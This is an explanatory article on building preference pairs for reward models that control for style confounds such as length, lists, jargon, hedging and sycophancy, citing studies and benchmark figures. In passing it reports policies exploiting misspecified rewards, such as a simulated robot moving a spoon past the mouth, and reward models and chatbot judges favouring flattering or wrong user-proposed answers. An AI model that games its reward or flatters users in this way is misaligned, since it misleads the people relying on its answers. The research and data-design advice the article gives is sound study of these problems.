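# Controlling for style when building preference data for reward models

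## How preference data can teach style instead of substance

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models on qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or clarity. The reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, one labeled better (the chosen response) and the other worse (the rejected response).

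A reward model can learn the wrong thing when chosen and rejected responses differ in more than the quality the labels are meant to record. If the chosen responses also tend to be longer, contain more bulleted lists, or come from one particular language model, the reward model can score those features instead. It will still look accurate on any test drawn from the same data. Controlling for style means building the pairs so that, as nearly as possible, only the intended quality explains the labels.

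### From pairs to a trained model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives an example of how preference data is collected. A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the labels are quite noisy even apart from any effect of style.

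To turn labels into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A response with a two-point lead has a probability of 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

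Developers then take a language model, attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on these two scores, so any property of the text that raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones will lower it, whether or not a labeller cared about that property.

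Developers then use the reward model to train a policy, the language model they want to improve. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses with higher scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the scores are reliable. Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use the scores. It samples N responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

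*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a ratio of probabilities in place of the score, so a DPO-trained policy, like a reward model, can learn misleading patterns in the pairs.

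### Where content and style get tied together

The target attribute is the quality the label should record, such as correctness or relevance. A style feature is a property of how a response presents its content, such as its length or its use of lists, hedging, flattery or jargon. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between attributes that determine the quality of an answer and attributes that merely correlate with it, and notes that the second group can be very large and partly unknown.

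The content and style of a response both depend on the prompt and on the generator, the language model that wrote it. The arrows below mean "influences".

```
prompt     -->  content        generator  -->  content
prompt     -->  style          generator  -->  style

content    -->  label
style      - ->  label    (only where style sways the labeller)
```

A stronger generator may get more answers right and also write longer ones. A question about work may draw more careful reasoning and a more formal tone. Style then correlates with content, even though the label depends only on content. A feature that correlates with the target attribute in the data is called a confound, and a model can learn it instead of the attribute.

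Some popular recipes deliberately tie the preference label to the model that wrote the response. In the preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). These pairs worked well for DPO-style training. But because the chosen response always comes from the larger model, any habit of that model predicts the label as well as its better answers do.

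The dashed arrow represents a different problem. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes it in its own diagram because human labellers sometimes pick a response for its length or flattery, which biases the label itself. Mixing up the lengths across pairs does not help, because labellers still pick the longer response. The builder has to make the two responses equal in length or change how people label.

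*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses "confounding" in a narrower sense, applying it mainly to the people who give the feedback. Suppose medical experts ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. If the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, that person's expertise influences both the text and the label, and a model trained on everyone's pooled labels cannot learn how much a layperson values jargon.

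### Two scoring rules that fit the same data

To see why a correlation between style and quality causes problems, suppose a response has only two measurable properties, quality and length, and the reward model scores it by a weighted sum of the two. In every training pair, the chosen response is one unit higher in quality and one unit longer than the rejected one.

Take a reward model with weight 2 on quality and 0 on length. The chosen response leads by two points, so the model predicts the label with probability 0.88. Now take a model with weight 0 on quality and 2 on length. The lead is again two points and the probability again 0.88. On the training data nothing separates the two models. Then comes a new pair, in which the better answer is one unit shorter:

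| Weights (quality, length) | Probability for the better answer when it is longer | Probability for the better answer when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The first model is right about the new pair and the last is confidently wrong.

More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. In every such pair, the lead equals the sum of the two weights, so the loss depends only on that sum. Adding pairs would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it would not help determine how the sum is split between the two weights.

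In practice, the training procedure settles the split between the two weights. If both start at zero and are trained by gradient descent, they rise at the same rate, toward the middle row of the table. If length is recorded in units half the size, so that the same gap counts as two, the length weight rises twice as fast. That change of units alone makes the resulting model prefer the longer, worse answer in the new pair. A real network has no such explicit units, but some features are surely easier to read off a text than others, and length is about the easiest.

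In real data, some pairs usually break the pattern, and only those pairs can help a reward model separate quality from length. If the chosen response is shorter in one pair in a hundred, a dataset of 10,000 pairs contains just 100 of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated responses. They labelled pairs by a fixed mix of two ratings, truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied how strongly the two were correlated in training. With no correlation, the reward model got 69.3% of new pairs right when they resembled the training data, and 64.5% when the two ratings ran in opposite directions. At a correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%.

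Scores on the familiar kind of test barely changed, while scores on the revealing kind fell by nearly seven points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so correlations in the damaging range are ordinary. Both ratings in this experiment measure substance, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how much real reward models favour length or tone.

More data also falls short for another reason. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyzes a linear model in which a genuine feature and a spurious one each track the label with some noise. Even with unlimited data, the best-fitting model puts weight on both, because each helps average out the noise in the other. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) adds that the weight on the spurious feature grows as the genuine one becomes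 harder to observe. This matters for reward models because a proof's correctness is much harder to judge than its length. A few exceptions in the data would therefore not be enough to bring the weight on length to zero, even if the reward model used them perfectly.

High test accuracy doesn't protect against this either. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 preference pairs each. In one task, a robot arm feeds a patient. The reward model ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded in only 60% of runs, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from the front of the face, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth predicted preferences as well as the absolute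 distance did. The reward model learned to use the signed distance and gave its highest scores to a spoon moving past the mouth and behind the head. On a second task, scratching an itch, test accuracy was 92.8% and the success rate was 1.3%. The features in these robot tasks are joint angles and distances, but reward models for chatbots are trained with the same loss and fail in the same way. The reward model learns a rule that works on the training data, and optimizing a policy against it then leads to cases where the rule fails.

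A binary label records which response won but not why, so one option is to ask labellers for more information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds short written reasons, such as "avoids collisions", to each preference. It reports reward accuracy up to 1.5 times that of its baselines when the correlations in the data shift.

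Changing the reward model's architecture can also help, but only if the training data varies enough. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three reward models on a dataset in which one group of prompts had labels for helpfulness and another had labels for harmlessness. When the type of prompt fully determined the type of label, all three models scored just under 55%, barely better than chance, on test data that swapped the label types between the groups. When the training data included some of these swapped combinations, all three improved, and the more elaborate designs outperformed the plain one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that builders of preference data should control what varies in their pairs instead of gathering them passively.

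### Tools from experimental design

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models. A farmer who plants one variety of wheat on good soil and another on poor soil cannot tell whether the variety or the soil caused a difference in yield. Ronald Fisher and others developed remedies for field trials in the 1920s and 1930s: group the plots into blocks of similar soil, plant every variety in each block, and vary several factors in all their combinations. The Bradley-Terry model comes from the same tradition. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 in "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs".

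Four of these ideas carry over to preference pairs, with style in the role of the soil.

- Matching pairs up responses that are equal, or nearly equal, on a chosen style feature.
- Blocking sorts the data into groups by a style feature or by source and balances the labels within each group, so that the longer response loses as often as it wins.
- A crossed design contains every combination of target attribute and style, such as right and wrong answers in both plain and formatted versions.
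- A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single attribute.

In the toy case, balancing the pairs by length is enough to determine both weights. If the better answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, and wins 88% of the time in both halves, then the quality and length weights must add up to 2 and also differ by 2. The quality weight must therefore be 2 and the length weight 0.

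*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) applies counterfactual pairs to text classification. Crowd workers rewrote film reviews so that negative ones became positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 80% of other original reviews correctly but only 51% of rewritten ones, about what guessing would achieve. It had put weight on words like "romantic" and "horror", which correlate with a review's sentiment but don't determine it. Training on 19,000 original reviews raised accuracy on rewritten ones to only 61%, while training on the 1,707 originals and their 1,707 rewrites raised it to 87%. The crowd workers had left "horror" in place, so the word now appeared equally often under both labels and no longer predicted either.

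Part of that gain comes from using the same pool of editors to write the training and test rewrites. But training on the combined set also beat training on an equal number of originals in almost all the tests on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter text. BERT, a larger pretrained network, had much less room to improve because it already classified 82% of the rewritten reviews correctly when trained on only the 1,707 originals.

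A later paper, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), tested the method on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The rewrites gave no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary new data, and sometimes made models less robust on examples designed to be hard.

Joshi and He attribute this to the features that editors leave unchanged. A sentence that followed from the text would contradict it if "eating" became "drinking" or "two children" became "three children". If the editors change only verbs, numbers stay constant across the two labels, as "horror" did in the film reviews, and the model learns to ignore them. In one of their tests, a model trained on edits that only inserted words scored 55% on examples built by negation, while a model trained on the same amount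 of unedited data scored 69%. Similarly, if every rewritten preference pair changes only factual accuracy, relevance never differs between the chosen and rejected responses, and the reward model could learn to ignore it along with length.

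## How strongly reward models favour length, formatting and tone

Length was the first style feature that researchers measured carefully in reward models, and the early results were discouraging. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public preference datasets and used each model to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The WebGPT dataset contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack takes its labels from upvotes on technical forums. RLCD consists of synthetic conversations in which the generator was prompted to make one response worse. All the models started from Llama 7B, which is small and old by current standards, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

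### Length in early reward models

Every policy produced longer responses after training. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Length explains almost none of the gain within a bin. These within-bin gains made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

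Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and trained policies on a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when the response hits a target length L. On WebGPT, a panel of AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained with a real reward model. On the other two datasets the formula came out a point ahead.

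A preference for long answers can't fully explain the judges' choices. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer WebGPT responses than the formula did (141 tokens against 118), but the judges preferred those only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

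The preference labels favoured longer responses only mildly. The longer response won in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Training amplified this into a strong preference in the reward models. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The training records suggest that the reward models came to favour length because it was easy to learn. On most pairs, the models never became confident either way. The pairs they ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones in which the longer response had won, and most of their confident mistakes came from scoring a longer, losing response too high.

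Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every length difference. The correlation between length and reward then vanished on WebGPT and Stack, but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned almost nothing when it couldn't rely on length.

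Developers have since curated their data with length in mind, and the simple preference for longer responses has weakened. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a check of a reward model on 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The model chose the longest candidate for 30.8% of prompts, compared with about 20% expected if it did not favour length and length was unrelated to quality.

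*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on 64 responses per prompt and found an average within-prompt correlation of only 0.10, ignoring sign. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the prompts and policies differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a fall from around 0.65 to 0.10.

Some developers now score responses against a written rubric, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points to the same length growth there as with preference labels. In one set of rubrics, criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses tended to satisfy more of them.

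### What a raw correlation leaves out

The figures above are correlations, and a correlation between reward and length is a poor measure of how much a reward model favours length. Return to the toy reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum, with weight a on quality and weight b on length. Fit a straight line to reward against length over some collection of responses, and its slope will be

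slope = b + a × s,

where s is the amount by which quality rises, on average, for each extra unit of length in that collection. A reward model that gives length no weight at all (b = 0) still shows a positive slope if the longer responses happen to be better. With a = 2, b = −0.5 and s = 0.4, the slope is +0.3. This reward model takes points off for length, and its scores still rise with length.

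Fein and colleagues found a positive rank correlation between reward and length for all five of their models on RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models. The correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.61, but four of the five models penalized long-windedness when tested directly.

Pooling responses to different prompts makes the correlation more misleading, because it then partly compares prompts with each other. Requests for essays, for example, draw longer responses than requests for dates. The Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so training doesn't determine whether essays as a group should score higher than dates. This probably partly explains why the pooled correlations of 0.27 to 0.61 are so much larger than the within-prompt average of 0.10.

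In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing average scores then wrongly suggested that beginning with a vowel lowered the reward. Their estimator, which rewrites each response twice so that unintended edits cancel out, put the effect near zero. Applied to several leading reward models, it gave much smaller effects for length than the raw comparison did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive measurement.

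Quality alone seems unlikely to explain the correlation between length and reward in the models of 2023. On WebGPT, the within-prompt correlation was 0.72. A reward model would have to track quality closely for quality alone to produce that figure, and this one ranked only 61.5% of pairs correctly. The explanation is more plausible for newer models. For both, comparing scores within counterfactual pairs would help separate the effect of length from that of quality.

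### Five features, changed one at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features:

- length, meaning extra words that add little
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's framing and praise for it
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

The researchers collected 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. They were crowd workers, except for vagueness, where the questions concerned language-processing research and three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

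Write Δs for the score of the exaggerated version minus the score of the plain one, and let 1[...] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δs > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ | 1[Δs > 0] − 1[most people prefer the exaggerated version] |.

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the version the model scores higher differs from the human majority's choice. Skew should match the rate at which humans prefer the exaggerated version. That rate need not be 50%, since people may have good reasons to want a list.

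Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models. On average, the models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. They scored the verbose version higher in 60.1%, while people chose it in 33.7%. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. The models' bias towards jargon shows only in the comparison with people, because 47.5% is close to an even split.

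Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. On average, the reward models favoured responses with more of a feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly favoured responses with less (−0.12).

Structure had by far the largest skew and the lowest disagreement between reward models and people, around 15%, because people chose lists about as often as the reward models did. The models' 89.5% preference for lists is therefore weak evidence of a bias. But the low disagreement is also little evidence that the models can tell when prose would have served better. Two judges who each pick the list in 89.5% of pairs can disagree in at most 21% of them, and would disagree in about 19% if their choices were unrelated.

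The human votes may also be unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement averaged 71.9% on the length pairs and 74.1% on the sycophancy pairs, while three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%. Voters could also answer "tie", which lowers the figure, but many of these choices were clearly close.

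This noise pushes measured disagreement toward 50%, so the 39.4% probably overstates how often the reward models disagree with a considered human judgement. It also pushes the human rate toward 50%, so the real gap for length may be wider than the measured 60.1% against 33.7%. The gap in rates is more reliable than the disagreement figure, although each human rate has a margin of error of about ten points because there are only about 90 usable pairs per feature. All four reward models were also trained on the same Skywork preference collection, so some of these preferences may come from that dataset.

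### When style competes with correctness

In most of those pairs neither version is wrong, so a preference for lists or long sentences does the user little harm. It does more harm when the answer in the preferred style is false.

RM-Bench, a public benchmark, tests correctness against style with a crossed design. According to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), it starts with detailed right and wrong answers formatted in Markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold text. A language model rewrites each answer as detailed plain text and again as a short plain answer. Pairing each of the three right versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine combinations. The right answer has the richer style in three of them, the wrong answer does in another three, and the styles match in the rest.

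Wang and colleagues ran it on a reward model they built from Gemma 2 9B. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) ran it on three other reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

| Reward model | Right answer has richer style | Styles match | Wrong answer has richer style |
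|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| GRM (2B) | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| INF (70B) | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 |

Every column uses the same questions, so the drop in accuracy from left to right comes from style, apart from any damage the rewriting did to the answers. When style favours the wrong answer, the models pick the right one only about half the time. The 70B model is more accurate in every column, but its accuracy falls by 40 points from the first column to the last, almost as much as the 41-point fall for a model one thirty-fifth its size. The 70B model scored 96.6% on the original RewardBench, an ordinary test set.

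The last column averages three pairings that mix length with formatting, so it doesn't show which feature lowers the score. One pairs a short right answer with a long plain wrong one, another pairs a long plain right answer with a wrong one in Markdown, and the third varies both length and formatting.

Shinoda and colleagues also split the RewardBench pairs by single features. FsfairX was right in 90.8% of pairs when the better response had more exclamation marks and in 71.1% when it had fewer. The 70B model was right in 97.9% and 90.7%, respectively. These natural pairs may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison has the same weakness as a raw correlation. The comparison for bold text is useless because every model scored either 66.7% or 100% when the better response had less of it, which suggests that the group contained only a few pairs.

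The effect of style depends heavily on the subject of the prompt. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five more reward models on the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer has the richer style. Average accuracy was 84.7% on safety prompts, 40.9% on mathematics, 32.4% on code and 26.1% on open-ended chat. On safety prompts, the label depends on whether the response should refuse, which a reward model can presumably detect easily whatever the formatting. In chat, the difference between right and wrong can be a single detail, which style outweighs.

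Liu and colleagues also built a test without any rewriting. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from 140,000 human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. In each pair, the voter chose the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The five reward models agreed with the voter in 20% to 51% of pairs, with an average of 32.8%.

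Part of that low score comes from how the pairs were selected. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of such lopsided comparisons, and a voter picks the better response 75% of the time. Voters would then choose the shorter response correctly in 30% of all comparisons and mistakenly in another 15%, so even a perfect reward model would agree with only two thirds of the votes in the test. But under the same assumptions, a reward model that ignored style and judged quality better than chance would still agree with more than half. Four of the five scored well below half. The test sample contains only English, single-turn prompts without code, so it covers the area where the RM-Bench results were worst.

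### Newer reward models that mark down long answers

The opposite holds for grade-school mathematics. Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, because adding words to a solution does not make a correct answer wrong. For each problem, they had Llama 3.1 8B try 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The researchers measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution above the incorrect one.

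| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins (%) | Verbose correct answer wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

The old DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers when their lengths are similar. Its 83.7% in the second column comes from favouring long text, not from skill at arithmetic. The four newer models can distinguish them, but all do so less accurately when the correct answer is long-winded. Padding the correct answer removes most of the AllenAI model's advantage over guessing.

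Some of the drop may be justified, because an 8B model can introduce mistakes when it rewrites a solution, and 477 words is too long for a children's arithmetic problem. A reward model should rank a concise correct solution above a padded one, but here it also ranks a wrong solution above the padded correct one, which is an error.

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data curation. The developers of the newer models selected training pairs to remove the preference for verbosity, and seem to have overcorrected. No experiment isolates the effect of that selection, so this explanation is an inference, but the formula for the slope shows how easily overcorrection can happen.

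A reward model with a = 2 and b = 0 has no length bias, but if quality in the data rises by 0.4 per unit of length, reward rises by 0.8 per unit. A developer who mistakes this slope for bias and subtracts 0.8 points per unit of length removes the correlation between reward and length, but makes the model worse by giving it a weight of −0.8 on length.

Shinoda and colleagues tested a correction of this type, which fits a curve to reward against length and subtracts it. On FsfairX, it raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on RM-Bench pairs with a richly styled wrong answer, but lowered it from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs with a richly styled right answer. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The bias reversed direction and shrank by about half. On the 2B model, the same method left the two accuracies nearly equal, at 67.0% and 69.5%, so whether a correction overshoots depends on the reward model.

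The direction of length bias can also differ within one family of reward models. Three of the models that penalize verbose arithmetic belong to the Skywork V2 line. A 1.7B model from the same line, one of the five that Liu and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena votes, agreed with voters who chose the shorter, plainer response only 22.9% of the time. Nobody seems to have run both tests on the same Skywork model, but these reward models most likely favour long responses in chat and short ones in mathematics.

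A single penalty on length would help in chat but do further harm in mathematics. Balancing a whole dataset so that longer responses win half the time can also fail, because chat pairs where the longer response wins can offset mathematics pairs where it loses. The balance has to hold within each kind of prompt. The balancing has worked if padding does not change how the reward model ranks a right answer against a wrong one.

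### Hedging and agreement with the user

Tone is harder to measure than the number of words or bullets, so researchers test it with fixed phrases. Fein and colleagues began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is", across four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. A sensible reward model would rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last.

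Adding a hedge to the correct answer cut reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Skywork V2 Llama 8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time on multiple-choice GSM8K questions.

A mild penalty for hedging would be reasonable, since a hedged correct answer is less useful than a plain one. But the penalty depended little on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the same Skywork model scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged one in 99.7% of cases when it could identify the correct answer, and in 98.6% when it could not. Results varied with the questions. On one trivia set, the AllenAI model correctly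 scored hedged wrong answers above plain ones 62.6% of the time.

Reward models did no better with explicit statements of confidence. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and tested whether the level that scored highest correlated with whether the reward model was right. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. These results come from one stock phrase and three labels, and reward models might respond differently to a hedge that says what is uncertain and why.

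To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a line to the prompt in which the user proposes an answer. They kept only questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user proposed nothing, which rules out ignorance of the answer as an explanation. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the share of cases in which reward models favoured the user's answer ranged from about 24% (Skywork V2 Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa). The AllenAI model, a recent one, reached 58%. For Skywork V2 Llama 8B, the rate ranged from 12% on trivia to 51% on multiple-choice arithmetic.

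Bharadwaj and colleagues' results on sycophancy look milder because they measured something different. They rewrote responses to be more agreeable in manner, and the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. When the general-purpose chatbots GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as judges, they chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Many developers now use such judges to label preference pairs, and these labels would add a bias toward flattery to the training data even if the reward model had none to begin with.

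## Choosing which features to control and checking the data for imbalance

Before balancing a dataset, its builder has to decide which features should not affect the label. This is easy for exclamation marks but hard for length, because a longer response may repeat itself or may answer a part of the question that the other response skips. Balancing length removes a distraction if the extra words are repetition, but it removes part of the target attribute if they help answer the question.

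### When length carries quality

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested answers made longer with and without useful content. GPT-4 answered 805 everyday instructions under various prompts, and a GPT-4 judge compared each set of answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times had a win rate below 50%, and answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost far more often than they won. But answers written to cover every relevant aspect beat the ordinary ones, which in turn beat answers written to be brief.

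The judge was a language model, and such judges often favour long text, so the experiment doesn't establish how much detail people want. Even so, the judge marked down length that added nothing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, acknowledges that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones. The right correlation between length and preference may therefore not be zero.

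The two situations have different causal diagrams. As before, the dashed arrow applies only where style sways the labeller.

```
Length comes from padding

  generator --> accuracy --> label
  generator --> padding  --> length - -> label

Length comes from content

  quality --> accuracy       --> label
  quality --> points covered --> label
              points covered --> length
```

In the upper diagram, holding length fixed blocks the path through padding and leaves the path through accuracy open. In the lower diagram, quality affects the label partly through the number of points covered, which epidemiologists would call a mediator. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, explain that adjusting for a mediator, whether by regression or by matching, removes the part of the effect that passes through it. Length is a consequence of the mediator here, so adjusting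 for length removes some of that part.

Suppose a typical answer makes five points in about 40 words each. An answer that omits one is 20% shorter. A builder who keeps only pairs whose lengths are within 10% of each other will discard most of the pairs in which one response omits a point. In those that remain, the more complete response uses fewer words per point, so the reward model may learn to reward terseness.

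Matching on a mediator can exaggerate the signal as well as weaken it. Smit and colleagues simulated the effect of education on breast cancer. Education lowered the risk by reducing smoking but raised it more by other routes. Overall, higher education raised the risk by 2 percentage points, but it appeared to raise it by 13 when smoking was held fixed. The same can happen with responses. If thoroughness earns an answer three points for accuracy and loses it one because its length tires the reader, the net gain is two points, but length-matched pairs will make it look like about three.

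### Deciding feature by feature

Choosing which features to control starts with writing down the target attribute. Fein and colleagues give a good example for length. They ask that, with correctness held fixed, verbosity alone should not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer, rather than asking for "global length neutrality".

The builder then lists candidate features and asks the same thing about each: if two responses made the same claims, would a competent judge still care about this feature? If not, it is safe to control. If so, it belongs to the target attribute. For many features the answer depends on the prompt, and the builder should record the exceptions. For a dataset meant to capture general helpfulness, the record might look like this:

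| Feature | Would a judge care if the claims were the same? | Exceptions to record |
|---|---|---|
| Extra words | No | The user asks for an essay or a set length |
| Lists and headings | Sometimes | Lists help with steps and comparisons, and hurt letters and stories |
| Jargon | Depends on the reader | Specialists who use the terms themselves |
| Hedging | Only when it reflects real uncertainty | Forecasts and medical questions need it more than arithmetic does |
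| Praise for the user | No | The user asks for encouragement |

Which features to control depends on the target attribute. If the label should record whether a layperson can follow the text, controlling for jargon would remove part of what the label is meant to measure.

To control for length, the builder should control padding, measured as words per claim, rather than raw word count, because only the number of words per claim can vary once the claims are fixed. Word count is an adequate substitute only where a complete answer has a roughly fixed size, as in grade-school arithmetic.

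People also disagree about style. In the preference dataset Community Alignment, many annotators rated enough conversations for researchers to study each annotator separately. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that 18% of the dataset's annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, although annotators overall clearly prefer lists. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for brevity, in the same conversation or a previous one. When people disagree about a feature, the builder can either record who gave each label or accept that the reward model will learn an average preference.

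Some prompts ask for a particular style, and style is then part of what the reward model should judge. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this case with 1,097 items. For each item, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

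Each of the four responses is right for its own prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ranked them the same way under every prompt would therefore get 50% of pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. The best of 24 reward models got 69.97% of pairs right and picked the best response 49.27% of the time. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since language models wrote the prompts and people checked only a fifth of the items. Even so, a reward model with no sensitivity to style would fail this test.

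In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) described each user's preferences in a profile. Each profile combined about 200 statements of moral and cultural values, taken from a World Values Survey respondent, with four invented style preferences, such as concise over verbose. Combining 288 profiles with variants of 24 conversations gave 165,888 comparisons. Without a profile, the best model chose the response that suited the user 42% of the time, compared with about 75% when it had one.

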